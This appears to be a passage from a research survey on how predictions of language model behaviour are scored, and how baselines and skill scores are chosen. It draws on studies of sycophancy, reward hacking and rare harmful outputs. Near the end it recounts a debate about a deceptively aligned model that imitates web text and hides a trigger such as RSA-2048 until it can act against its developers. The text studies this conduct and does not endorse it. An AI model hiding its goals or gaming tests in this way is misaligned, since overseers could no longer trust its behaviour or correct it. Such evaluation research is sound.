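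Hu and colleagues rescored eight of their models with Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the order hardly changed. GPT-4.1 fell from third to fifth, behind two DeepSeek models, but the three were within 0.001 of each other. The correlation with their original score was 0.92. This supports their main ranking but is little evidence about KL divergence, which they left out, because the two scores they compared are both bounded and lenient about rare answers.

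Chen and colleagues' comparison is more useful because it includes the log score. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the overall shares of answers, where they knew both distributions. For predictions about individuals, each of whom gave one answer, they used log loss and the Brier score. The table shows how much worse four models did on World Values Survey questions than a simple formula that predicts answers from a person's demographic details.

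| Model | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score | Excess Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

All four models did worse than the formula on every score, but the size of the gap depends on the score. The smallest Llama model's gap is more than four times the larger one's on log loss, but only twice as large on the Brier score. This would happen if the smallest model gave very low probabilities to answers that people chose. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B are also in a different order on log loss than on the other two scores, though rounding could account for the reversal on the Brier score. The smallest model's figures are the least reliable, because 85% of its answers to these questions were invalid and were excluded from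 the scoring.

UnpredictaBench checks KS@100 against Jensen–Shannon divergence and a version of the Wasserstein distance, but these scores can rank models differently. On the questions written in ordinary language, Nemotron 3 Super 120B had by far the best KS@100, at 40.34%, and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.48. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed only 5.04% of these questions but had a much better divergence of 0.25. Abaskohi and colleagues describe the three scores as broadly consistent, though their appendix acknowledges a "consistent tension" between the pass rate and the distance measures.

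Changing the temperature produces the same conflict within one model. These results are for Nemotron 3 Super 120B, averaged over the questions based on text and on code. The Wasserstein figure is how many standard deviations the distance is above what chance alone would produce.

| Temperature | KS@100 (higher is better) | Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better) | Wasserstein distance, standardised (lower is better) |
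|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 0.32 | 7.03 |
| 0.7 | 20.0% | 0.36 | 6.83 |
| 1.0 | 34.2% | 0.39 | 6.67 |
| 1.5 | 39.4% | 0.45 | 6.50 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence alone would suggest that the model imitates randomness best at a temperature of 0.1, when it gives nearly the same answer every time. That can't be right for a task that requires varied answers. The calculation may be partly responsible. To apply the divergence to numbers, Abaskohi and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each sample, and the score depends on how wide a curve the software fits to 100 values. Jensen–Shannon divergence on a four-point scale needs no such curve, so this result is more a reason for caution about estimating densities from small samples than about the divergence itself.

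## Scores for predicted behaviour rates and yes/no outcomes

Many evaluators ask the predictor for the rate of one behaviour in each of several situations, instead of a full distribution over the answers to each prompt. The behaviour might be abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. The evaluator measures how often the target model shows it in each situation and compares the measured rates with the predicted ones.

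Estimating a behaviour rate for a situation takes fewer samples than estimating a distribution for each prompt, because one situation can cover many prompts. Asking 20 chemistry questions once each gives a rough rate for chemistry, though it reveals little about the distribution for any one question. Rates also suit the questions developers tend to have, such as where a model misbehaves most, or whether the next model will misbehave more than the current one. But pooling hides differences between prompts. A rate of 20% could mean that the model gives in a fifth of the time on every question, or that it always gives in on a fifth of the questions.

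KL divergence would still work for such rates, but most evaluators use other scores, and each of them ignores something.

### What each score ignores

Let yᵢ be the measured rate in situation i and qᵢ the predicted rate, and let a bar mark an average over situations.

- *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the two lists rise and fall together:

 r = Σ (qᵢ − q̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (qᵢ − q̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

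It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship and −1 if they lie on a falling line.
- *Rank correlation* (Spearman's, which Mills and colleagues also reported) applies the same formula to each rate's rank.
- *Mean absolute error* is the average of |qᵢ − yᵢ|.
- *Signed bias* is the average of qᵢ − yᵢ, so a negative bias means the predictor underestimates overall.
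- *Multiplicative error* is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller.

Suppose a target model abandons correct answers 2%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the time in four subjects. The table shows the scores for four sets of predictions.

| Predicted rates | Correlation | Mean absolute error (points) | Signed bias (points) | Largest multiplicative error | Average KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
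| 22%, 30%, 40%, 60% | 1.00 | 20 | +20 | 11 | 0.116 |
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% | 1.00 | 9 | −9 | 2 | 0.043 |
| 0.2%, 10%, 20%, 40% | 1.00 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 10 | 0.007 |
| 18%, 18%, 18%, 18% | undefined | 12 | 0 | 9 | 0.072 |

Correlation doesn't penalise a predictor for overestimating every rate by the same amount or for halving every rate. It therefore isn't strictly proper, since the true rates and the true rates plus 20 percentage points score equally well. Mean absolute error barely penalises the prediction of 0.2% for a rate of 2%, which is too low by a factor of ten. Signed bias is zero for the constant prediction because its overestimates and underestimates cancel. Multiplicative error doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so it penalises a prediction of two in a million for a rate of one in a million as much as a prediction of 40% for a rate of 20%.

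### Correlation and noise ceilings

Correlation suits an evaluator who mainly wants to know which situations are riskier. Blandfort and Pawar chose it for this reason when they compared fifteen prediction methods on nine evaluations. They tested six small and mid-size models, plus three larger ones with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve model entries. In the sycophancy evaluation, each situation is a subject from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user insists on a different one. Other evaluations cover lying under pressure, demographic bias and breaking company rules while working as an airline's agent.

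Correlation also avoided a problem with their set-up. They asked for predictions at temperature 0 but measured behaviour over repeated samples, sometimes at a higher temperature. This mismatch could shift the overall level of the predictions, but it should affect the order of the situations much less.

A low correlation can come from a bad prediction or from noisy measurements. To separate the two, evaluators estimate a *noise ceiling*, the correlation that a perfect predictor would get. Suppose the true rates have variance V across situations, and measuring them from a limited number of responses adds noise with variance E. Two independent measurements of the same rates then have an expected correlation of about V/(V + E), known as the *reliability*. A perfect predictor has no noise of its own, so its correlation with one measurement is higher:

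ceiling = √( V / (V + E) )

If the true rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the evaluator measures each rate with 20 questions, the noise has a standard deviation of about 9 points and the ceiling is 0.76. With 100 questions per situation, the ceiling rises to 0.93.

Blandfort and Pawar estimated the reliability by simulation, generating pairs of artificial measurements from the measured rates and sample sizes. They dropped 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation because the reliability was below 0.5 or the model behaved the same way in every situation. Their ceilings are probably a little too high, because the simulation treats the measured rates as the true rates, and noise makes measured rates more spread out than true ones. In the example with 20 questions, this method would give a ceiling of about 0.84 instead of 0.76.

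The table shows the average correlation for some of the methods, and the median correlation as a share of the ceiling.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts its own rate from a description of the situation | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Model predicts its own rate from its measured rates in other situations | +0.19 | 0.23 |
| Model predicts its own rate from the exact test questions | +0.24 | 0.27 |
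| Model predicts the rate of AI agents in general from the exact questions | +0.28 | 0.36 |
| Average measured rate of the other models | +0.53 | 0.69 |

A correlation of 0.24 is weak. A single straight line fitted to the predictions would explain only about 6% of the variation in the rates (0.24 squared). The models also predicted no better when asked about themselves than about AI agents in general, so there is little sign that they were using knowledge of their own habits. The average behaviour of other models was a much better guide, but not for every behaviour. Its correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking, where a model picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points, and −0.09 for breaking the airline's rules.

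The results differ somewhat on the other scores. Showing a model the exact questions raised the average correlation from 0.04 to 0.24 but only reduced the mean absolute error from 25 points to 23. The signed bias improved more, from −19 points to −9. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' predictions from a description were also 15 points lower for "you" than for AI agents in general. An evaluator who looked only at correlation could miss this difference.

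Another problem with correlation is that it is undefined when the predicted or measured rates don't vary. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would abandon 0% of its correct answers in every subject, and Blandfort and Pawar counted its correlation as zero, the same score they would expect from random guessing. When the *measured* rates are all zero, they leave that combination of model and evaluation out of the average. For example, GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in any of the ten test situations of one evaluation. A prediction of 0% for every situation would have been exactly right and would have received full credit under absolute error or KL divergence, but its correlation would still have been undefined. The best-behaved models are therefore the most likely to be left out of the average.

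Single correlations are also unreliable, because each uses only 7 to 33 situations. With seven situations, predictions unrelated to the behaviour have a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 more than a third of the time, so only the averages deserve much weight. Switching to rank correlation changed no method's average by more than 0.05.

### Ratios for rare behaviour

Absolute error is almost useless for scoring forecasts of rates far below 1%. To forecast rates of undesired behaviour before a release, OpenAI takes past conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. A grading model then counts how often each type of undesired behaviour appears. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested these forecasts on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.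 They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2. The absolute error is only 0.03 percentage points, but a company that prepared for 17 cases in a million responses would get 352. The multiplicative error of 21 shows much better how wrong the forecast was. Williams and colleagues prefer ratios because they care most about errors that substantially change how many cases of harm to expect.

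Ratios need an adjustment when a count is zero. Williams and colleagues estimate the rate from K cases in N responses as (K + ½)/(N + 1), so no cases in 100,000 responses gives a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000. Even with this adjustment, ratios are noisy for very rare behaviour. If a behaviour has a true rate of 2 per 100,000 responses and the evaluator simulates 200,000 responses, the expected count is four, and the estimate will be off by a factor of 1.5 or more about 45% of the time by chance alone.

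OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates. A high correlation is fairly easy to get here, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. In the rates they list for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 with the outcomes, but using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts gives 0.87.

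Developers often want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common, and predicting this is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's older method, "Challenging Prompts", which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all tracked behaviours, including those Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes this large.

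The comparison depends on the cut-off. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the older method 9 times. Three of the older method's six misses on large changes were for extremist content, where it found no cases in any release and so predicted no change. Direction accuracy also ignores the size of a change, so a correct prediction counts the same for an 18-fold change as for a 1.5-fold one.

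Because ratios multiply, they also help separate the causes of an error. The forecast for GPT-5.4 could be wrong because people talked to it differently than they had to GPT-5.2, or because the simulation didn't reproduce the real system. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

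However, multiplicative error isn't proper, which is a serious weakness. Take the predictor from an earlier example that gives 90% probability to a rate of 0.1% and 10% probability to a rate of 50%. Its mean belief is 5.1%, but it minimises its expected multiplicative error by reporting about 0.75%. The expected error is then 13, compared with 47 if it reports the mean. Optimising for this score will therefore lead a predictor to understate the chance of a serious problem.

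For their preregistered tests, Williams and colleagues switched to a proper score, the negative log-likelihood per response. If θ is the measured rate and p the forecast, this is

−θ ln p − (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)

which is the cross-entropy between the measured and predicted distributions, so it ranks forecasts as KL divergence does and gives rare behaviour just as little weight. The 21-fold error on calculator hacking costs about 0.0007 nats. A much smaller error of 2.5-fold on "fabricated facts", which the simulation put at 127 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 322, costs 0.0010.

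This affected the main result. The simulation predicted 11 of the 20 behaviours better than repeating GPT-5.2's rates did, but its average score was slightly worse, so the test gave no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66). Excluding fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. An evaluator who cares equally about all 20 behaviours might reasonably prefer the ratio here, but the likelihood is the better choice for getting predictors to report their honest beliefs.

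### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Five OpenAI models wrote new final responses for about 100,000 of these conversations, and the paper compares the rates of 19 types of undesired behaviour in these responses with the rates in real use.

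For 95% of the forecasts, the error was within 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 11. The correlation was 0.65. Within each type of behaviour, the rank correlation across models averaged 0.57, so the old conversations also helped predict which models would show a behaviour most. When Williams and colleagues compared data sources on three of the models, the average multiplicative error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Public data can therefore give an outside auditor a rough but useful estimate for ordinary chat.

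The forecasts were worse for six behaviours that mostly arise when a model works with tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that these errors were about 37 times as large as the others, but that can't refer to multiplicative error as defined here. Multiplicative error is never below 1, so nearly a third of the behaviours would be off by a factor of 37 or more, yet only 5% of the forecasts were off by more than a factor of 11. Sheahan and Carroll also found that the forecasts for these six behaviours were worse when scored by "binomial NLL regret". Regret usually means the excess over the best possible score, and here that excess would be the KL divergence multiplied by the number of responses.

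### Forecasting the worst case

An average rate can be the wrong target if a single failure would be serious. A developer may test a thousand prompts and then receive millions, and the most dangerous of those millions will probably be worse than anything in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad it will be. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model produces a harmful response, which is often tiny but not zero. They then convert it to

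ψ = −ln(−ln p)

On this scale, a probability of one in a million becomes −2.6, 1% becomes −1.5 and 50% becomes 0.4, so differences between very small probabilities remain visible. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest values of ψ and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They then extend the line to predict the value of ψ for the worst prompt in a larger set.

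Suppose p is at least one in a million for the top 1% of prompts, and at least one in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. A straight line in ψ means −ln p falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to 6.1 for 10,000 prompts and 4.1 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce the harmful response about 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the worst of the 1,000 tested prompts.

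Jones and colleagues score forecasts by absolute error and by the absolute difference between base-10 logarithms, because each measure reveals failures that the other misses. In their main test, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The average absolute errors were all below 0.02, but almost any method would look good on that measure. The average log error was 1.7 for their method, which is a factor of 50, and 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the values of ψ, which is a factor of about 250. Since 72% of the forecasts from their method were within a factor of ten, a minority of very large errors must account for much of its average.

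When the probabilities are large, absolute error is a more useful score than log error. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for harmful instructions. The average log error was only 0.17, a factor of 1.5, but the absolute error was 17 percentage points, which a developer would probably care about.

Neither score distinguishes overestimates from underestimates, although underestimates are more dangerous because they give false reassurance. Jones and colleagues therefore also count how often each method underestimated, which was 34% of the time for theirs and 72% for the simpler one.

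The extrapolation can be badly wrong if the test lacks a rare but dangerous type of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, in one example by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

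A small KL divergence between the test prompts and the real ones doesn't protect against this. A type of prompt that makes up one in a million real prompts adds almost nothing to the divergence but turns up about a thousand times in a billion conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the gap between the two worst cases can be arbitrarily large, however small the KL divergence is.

Their remedy is to train the target model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. They score forecasts by the squared error in log probability, which penalises a few huge misses more than absolute error would. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, training reduced this squared error about 60-fold, which means the typical miss, measured in orders of magnitude, shrank about eightfold.

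Training a model on a prediction score can make it more predictable by making its behaviour worse. In one version of the password game without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method prevents most of this by blocking the part of each update that would raise a prompt's risk. Anyone who trains a model to be predictable should report its behaviour rates alongside the prediction error.

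### Predicting whether an edit changes behaviour

Some evaluators turn a change in a rate into a yes/no question. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a benchmark that starts with odd things models do in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating AI agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

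The predictor reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, and gives the probability that the edit would change the behaviour rate by at least 30 points. Karvonen and colleagues count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out the cases in between. Leaving these out makes the labels reliable, since with 30 responses per rate, chance can easily produce a difference of 10 points or more. It also removes the borderline edits that are hardest to predict, so the scores are probably higher than they would be for edits in general.

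They score the predictions by accuracy and by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Given only the conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814, GPT-5.5 scored 0.819 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.793 on claims about Gemma. Three tools for reading Gemma's internal activity didn't improve any of these scores.

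Like rank correlation, AUROC depends only on order. Suppose half the claims in a test set are true, and a predictor gives 90% to every true claim and 80% to every false one. Its AUROC is perfect, but its accuracy is 50%, because every prediction is above 50% and so counts as "true". Its average log loss is 0.86 nats, worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% for every claim.

Similarly, one of the tools, which describes a model's internal activity in ordinary words, made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, while AUROC barely moved, from 0.814 to 0.808. This shift matters to someone using the predictor to find out which edits change the behaviour.

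The predictors already give probabilities, so an evaluator could apply the log score to them without collecting new data. That would penalise misplaced confidence, but the question would still be only whether the rate moves by 30 points, so a fall from 87% to 37% and a fall from 87% to 3% would both count as true. To test whether a predictor can predict how much an edit changes the rate, the evaluator could ask for the new rate and score the answer by KL divergence. For the renamed parameters, where the new rate was 1 in 30, a prediction of 10% would score 0.03 nats and a prediction of no change would score 1.81.

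## Baselines and what a good score shows

In ALMANACS, GPT-4 predicted flan-alpaca's answers with an average KL divergence of 0.10 nats. That score alone doesn't show whether the predictions were good, because the difficulty of the task depends on how much the target model's answers vary between prompts. If a target model answers yes between 45% and 55% of the time on every prompt, a predictor that always predicts 50% never scores worse than about 0.005, so 0.10 would be a bad result. If the target model answers yes 5% of the time on half the prompts and 95% of the time on the others, always predicting 50% scores 0.495, so 0.10 would be a good result.

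Comparisons between whole language models need a reference point too. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated KL divergences between models from 10,000 texts, in bits per byte of text. A divergence of 0.1 is large for two versions of the same model saved 1,000 training steps apart, but roughly typical for two copies of a model trained with different random seeds. It is tiny for two models of different types, where the median is 2.2. These per-byte figures don't carry over to single answers. The texts averaged 972 bytes, so 0.1 bits per byte is about 67 nats per text.

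### Skill scores

A *skill score* compares the predictor with a simple *baseline predictor* on the same prompts:

skill = 1 − (predictor's average KL divergence) / (baseline's average KL divergence)

The result is the share of the baseline's error that the predictor removes. A perfect predictor gets 1, one that matches the baseline gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score, with no lower limit. The table applies the formula to figures that Mills and colleagues published for flan-alpaca, with the average-answer predictor as the baseline.

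| Topic | Average answer, KL (nats) | GPT-4 without explanations, KL (nats) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring decisions | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Advanced AI risk | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Strange hypotheticals | 0.07 | 0.08 | −0.14 |

GPT-4 has a lower KL divergence on strange hypotheticals than on advanced AI risk only because flan-alpaca's answers to the strange hypotheticals vary less. On the strange hypotheticals, GPT-4 did no better than predicting the average answer. The published figures are rounded to two decimal places, so the skill of 0.33 could be anything from 0.28 to 0.39, and the 0.86 anything from 0.81 to 0.90.

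Statisticians use this formula to describe how well a model fits its data. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) discusses the Kullback–Leibler R², a version that Cameron and Windmeijer described in 1997. Its baseline is a model containing only a constant. A fitted model that includes a constant can't do worse than the constant alone on the data used to fit it, so this R² is never negative, whereas a skill score on new prompts can be.

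The formula needs KL divergences, not cross-entropies. In the expense-claim example, a prediction of 60% has a cross-entropy of 0.592 and a perfect prediction has 0.500. With 60% as the baseline, using cross-entropies would give the perfect prediction a skill of only about 0.15. For the same reason, an evaluator who estimates the KL divergences from a few runs per prompt should first correct both for sampling bias.

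The evaluator should also average the KL divergences across prompts before dividing, much as SimBench does. Otherwise, a single prompt that the baseline predicts almost perfectly can outweigh all the others.

Dividing by the baseline's score can also reward dishonest predictions on a very small test. Suppose a test has one prompt, the baseline prediction is 20%, and the predictor assigns equal probability to true rates of 10% and 50%. Its honest prediction is the average, 30%. But the baseline's KL divergence is 0.037 if the true rate is 10% and 0.223 if it is 50%, so a given KL divergence lowers the predictor's skill score about six times as much in the first case. Predicting 16% therefore maximises its expected skill score. With hundreds of unrelated prompts, the problem disappears because the baseline's average score hardly depends on any one of them.

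### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is a uniform prediction, as in SimBench. It needs no data about the target model, but it is often too easy to beat. Suppose a target model answers yes 60% of the time on one prompt and 100% of the time on another. Predicting 50% for both gives an average KL divergence of 0.357, and predicting 80% for both gives 0.164. The 80% prediction therefore has a skill of 0.54 over the uniform baseline, although it doesn't distinguish between the two prompts.

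The average answer is a better default because no other constant prediction has a lower average KL divergence. A predictor can only beat it by knowing something about how the answers differ between prompts. If M is the average of the observed distributions Pᵢ, the baseline's score is

average of D(Pᵢ‖M) = H(M) − average of H(Pᵢ)

In the example this is 0.5004 − 0.3365 = 0.1639 nats. This quantity is the *mutual information* between the prompt and the answer, which is how much a person learns about the answer, on average, from knowing the prompt. A skill of 0.33 over the average answer therefore means the predictor has captured about a third of that information.

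In practice, the average usually comes from earlier prompts, so it may not match the test prompts exactly. Other baselines use earlier prompts more fully, and GPT-4's skill on ALMANACS changes a lot depending on which one the evaluator picks:

| Baseline (flan-alpaca) | Advanced AI risk | Hiring decisions | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Nearest question | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
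| Average of three nearest questions | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression | 0.29 | 0.60 | −0.36 |

On sycophancy, GPT-4 looks slightly better than the average answer and clearly worse than a logistic regression. The logistic regression is the baseline that matters to someone who just wants good predictions, since it takes little compute and they could use it instead. Copying the answer to the nearest question is a weaker baseline than the average answer on two of these topics, as it was for flan-alpaca overall.

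Other models' behaviour is a good baseline for testing whether a predictor captures anything specific to the target model. Language models behave alike in many ways, so a predictor could do well using only how they usually behave. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the average rate of a behaviour across the other models was a much better guide to a model's behaviour than the model's own predictions.

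To find out whether some piece of information helps, the evaluator can use the same predictor without that information as the baseline. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does this for explanations, with accuracy as the score:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This is the skill formula with the share of wrong predictions in place of the KL divergence. Across 18 models, explanations the models gave of their own answers removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' mistakes and raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. The ratio becomes unreliable when the predictor is already very accurate. On 1,000 questions, a rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% gives a ratio of 0.5, but that rise depends on just ten questions.

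The paper also uses a more demanding baseline, an explanation written by a different model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger, which suggests that they contained something specific to the model that wrote them. But an average gain can hide serious failures. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it avoided active intervention when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it steered the car into the men, contrary to its explanation.

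In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes that a developer predict the results of tests it hasn't run, and that a regulator compare the developer's accuracy with that of a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computing power was used to train it. This human baseline is a better comparison than the 50% accuracy that his worked example treats as chance, because if a model succeeds at 90% of the tasks, anyone who always predicts success is right 90% of the time.

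### A benchmark of self-prediction

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) built the benchmark in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* around this problem. Its nine tasks, based on maths, coding, safety and fairness questions, test how well models answer questions about their own behaviour. In one task, the model predicts whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer. If edits change the answer only 5% of the time, a model that always predicts "no change" scores 0.95 out of 1, even though its predictions don't depend on the edits.

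Zeng and his colleagues would learn little from the raw score alone, so they subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the overall pattern of the model's behaviour.

The dummy baseline gives the most common answer in yes/no and multiple-choice tasks, and the average rate in tasks that ask for a rate. In tasks with free-text answers, its score is zero.

A predicted rate scores 1 minus the squared error. In one coding question, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted that its solution would call at least one of a list of built-in functions, such as "max" or "len", 92% of the time. Only one of its five solutions did so, a rate of 20%, so the prediction scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.48. The KL divergence is 1.54 nats, about 17 times the 0.092 in the expense-claim example. A score of 0.48 out of 1 makes such a large error look mediocre, which is another reason to compare squared-error scores with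 a baseline. The 20% is also only a rough estimate, because a model that called one of these functions half the time would still have a 19% chance of doing so in at most one of five solutions.

The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. Even perfect self-prediction would average no more than about 0.54 over the nine tasks, because the dummy's score is subtracted. On a yes/no task, the dummy is right at least half the time, so the skill can't exceed 0.5. On a task about rates, it can't exceed the variance of the true rates, which is at most 0.25. Zeng and colleagues describe all the models as far from the maximum of 1, which overstates the gap, but the best result is still well short of 0.54.

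Dividing the difference between the model's score and the dummy's by the room for improvement, as the skill formula for KL divergence does, would make the maximum 1 for every task. If the dummy scores 0.95 and the model scores 0.97, the difference is 0.02 and the ratio is 0.02/0.05 = 0.40. The difference is steadier when there is little room for improvement, while the ratio is easier to compare across tasks.

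Models that were stronger overall weren't reliably better at predicting their own behaviour. In one maths problem, Alex's weight worked out at 498 pounds, and an edit added a note giving his recorded weight as 497. The note changed GPT-5.5's final answer in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both had predicted that it would make no difference. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction and got full marks, because the note changed its answer in only three runs and the task counts only the most common answer.

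Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, improved average skill in all three model families that Zeng and colleagues trained. However, the improvement may not reflect self-knowledge. When they trained Qwen and Llama models to predict how often an edit would change an answer, the Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. In another pairing, Qwen with GPT-OSS, a model did have an advantage in predicting itself. Skill over the dummy predictor therefore shows that a model has some information about how its behaviour varies, but only a comparison with other predictors can show whether they lack that information.

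### What accurate prediction proves

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a law requiring developers to predict a powerful model's next-token probabilities before deploying it, on a few hundred prompts chosen by the government. They couldn't run the model, or use other AIs whose outputs they couldn't predict to the same standard. For a prompt about what humans finally did in 2042, they might predict that the most likely next word was "unlocked", at 4%, followed by "achieved", at 1.5%. They would pass if their average error in log probability stayed within a fixed tolerance. Turner didn't give a formula for the error, but KL divergence would be a natural choice.

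Turner thought that developers would need to understand a model deeply to predict it so precisely. The rule would also give companies a commercial reason to study their models and to build more predictable ones. He acknowledged that the rule might be far too strict, because probably nobody could predict even a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters this way.

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, replied with an argument he had already made in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). Success on prompts that an evaluator can test need not carry over to the dangerous cases, some of which nobody can test. For example, a model could behave badly only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, which no evaluator could put in a prompt because the number is so large that nobody has managed to factor it. He also doubted that good predictions require understanding, since someone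 could become very good at predicting ordinary web text, or train a similar model and see what it does.

He combined the two points in an example. Suppose a highly capable model has goals of its own but imitates web text perfectly because doing so serves those goals. Anyone who predicts web text well will also predict this model well, until it sees a good opportunity to act against its developers.

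Turner replied that a hidden trigger like RSA-2048 was unlikely to arise in real training. He agreed that knowledge of web text would help a predictor, but expected that a tight enough tolerance would force developers to model the network's internal workings. He meant his restriction on other AIs to rule out training a similar model, though he accepted that it needed more careful wording. He also suggested asking developers to predict what happens after someone edits the model's internal activity, where statistics about web text would help much less.

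Hubinger answered that a guess about which dangerous models are realistic wasn't enough to certify a model as safe. Turner agreed, and on 26 June 2023 he withdrew the claim that passing the test would be sufficient for deployment, though he still thought the test was useful alongside others. In March 2024 he added a note disowning the whole post because he no longer believed in *deceptive alignment*, the idea that a model might pretend to share its developers' goals during training. His change of mind was about how dangerous such models are, and it didn't settle how much a good prediction shows about a developer's understanding.

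Baselines partly answer Hubinger's second objection. If a model of ordinary web text, or an older model from the same company, also meets the tolerance, meeting it is no evidence of special understanding. The evaluator can measure how much better the developers predict than those baselines do. Even a large improvement would be limited evidence of understanding, because, as Mills and colleagues point out, someone with a copy of the target model's weights can predict its behaviour perfectly while understanding very little.

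A better baseline can't solve the problem of untested cases. In a follow-up comment, Hubinger argued that a test of understanding should guarantee something about the worst case. An average KL divergence gives no such guarantee, because errors on rare prompts hardly affect it.

Failing such a test may be more informative than passing it. Chan argues that developers who can't predict the results of some additional tests probably can't predict how the model will behave in the real world either. A regulator could then ask for more testing or closer monitoring. But Chan also notes that running the additional tests without asking for predictions might be simpler, and that all developers may predict so badly that the scores don't distinguish them.

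### Making the target model easier to predict

A developer can also improve a prediction score by changing the target model. Suppose a model says yes 20% of the time on half the test prompts and 80% on the other half, and the developer predicts 40% and 60%. The KL divergence is 0.092. The developer then trains the model to say yes 98% of the time on the first half and 100% on the second, and predicts 99% for every prompt. The KL divergence falls to 0.007, although the developer can no longer distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

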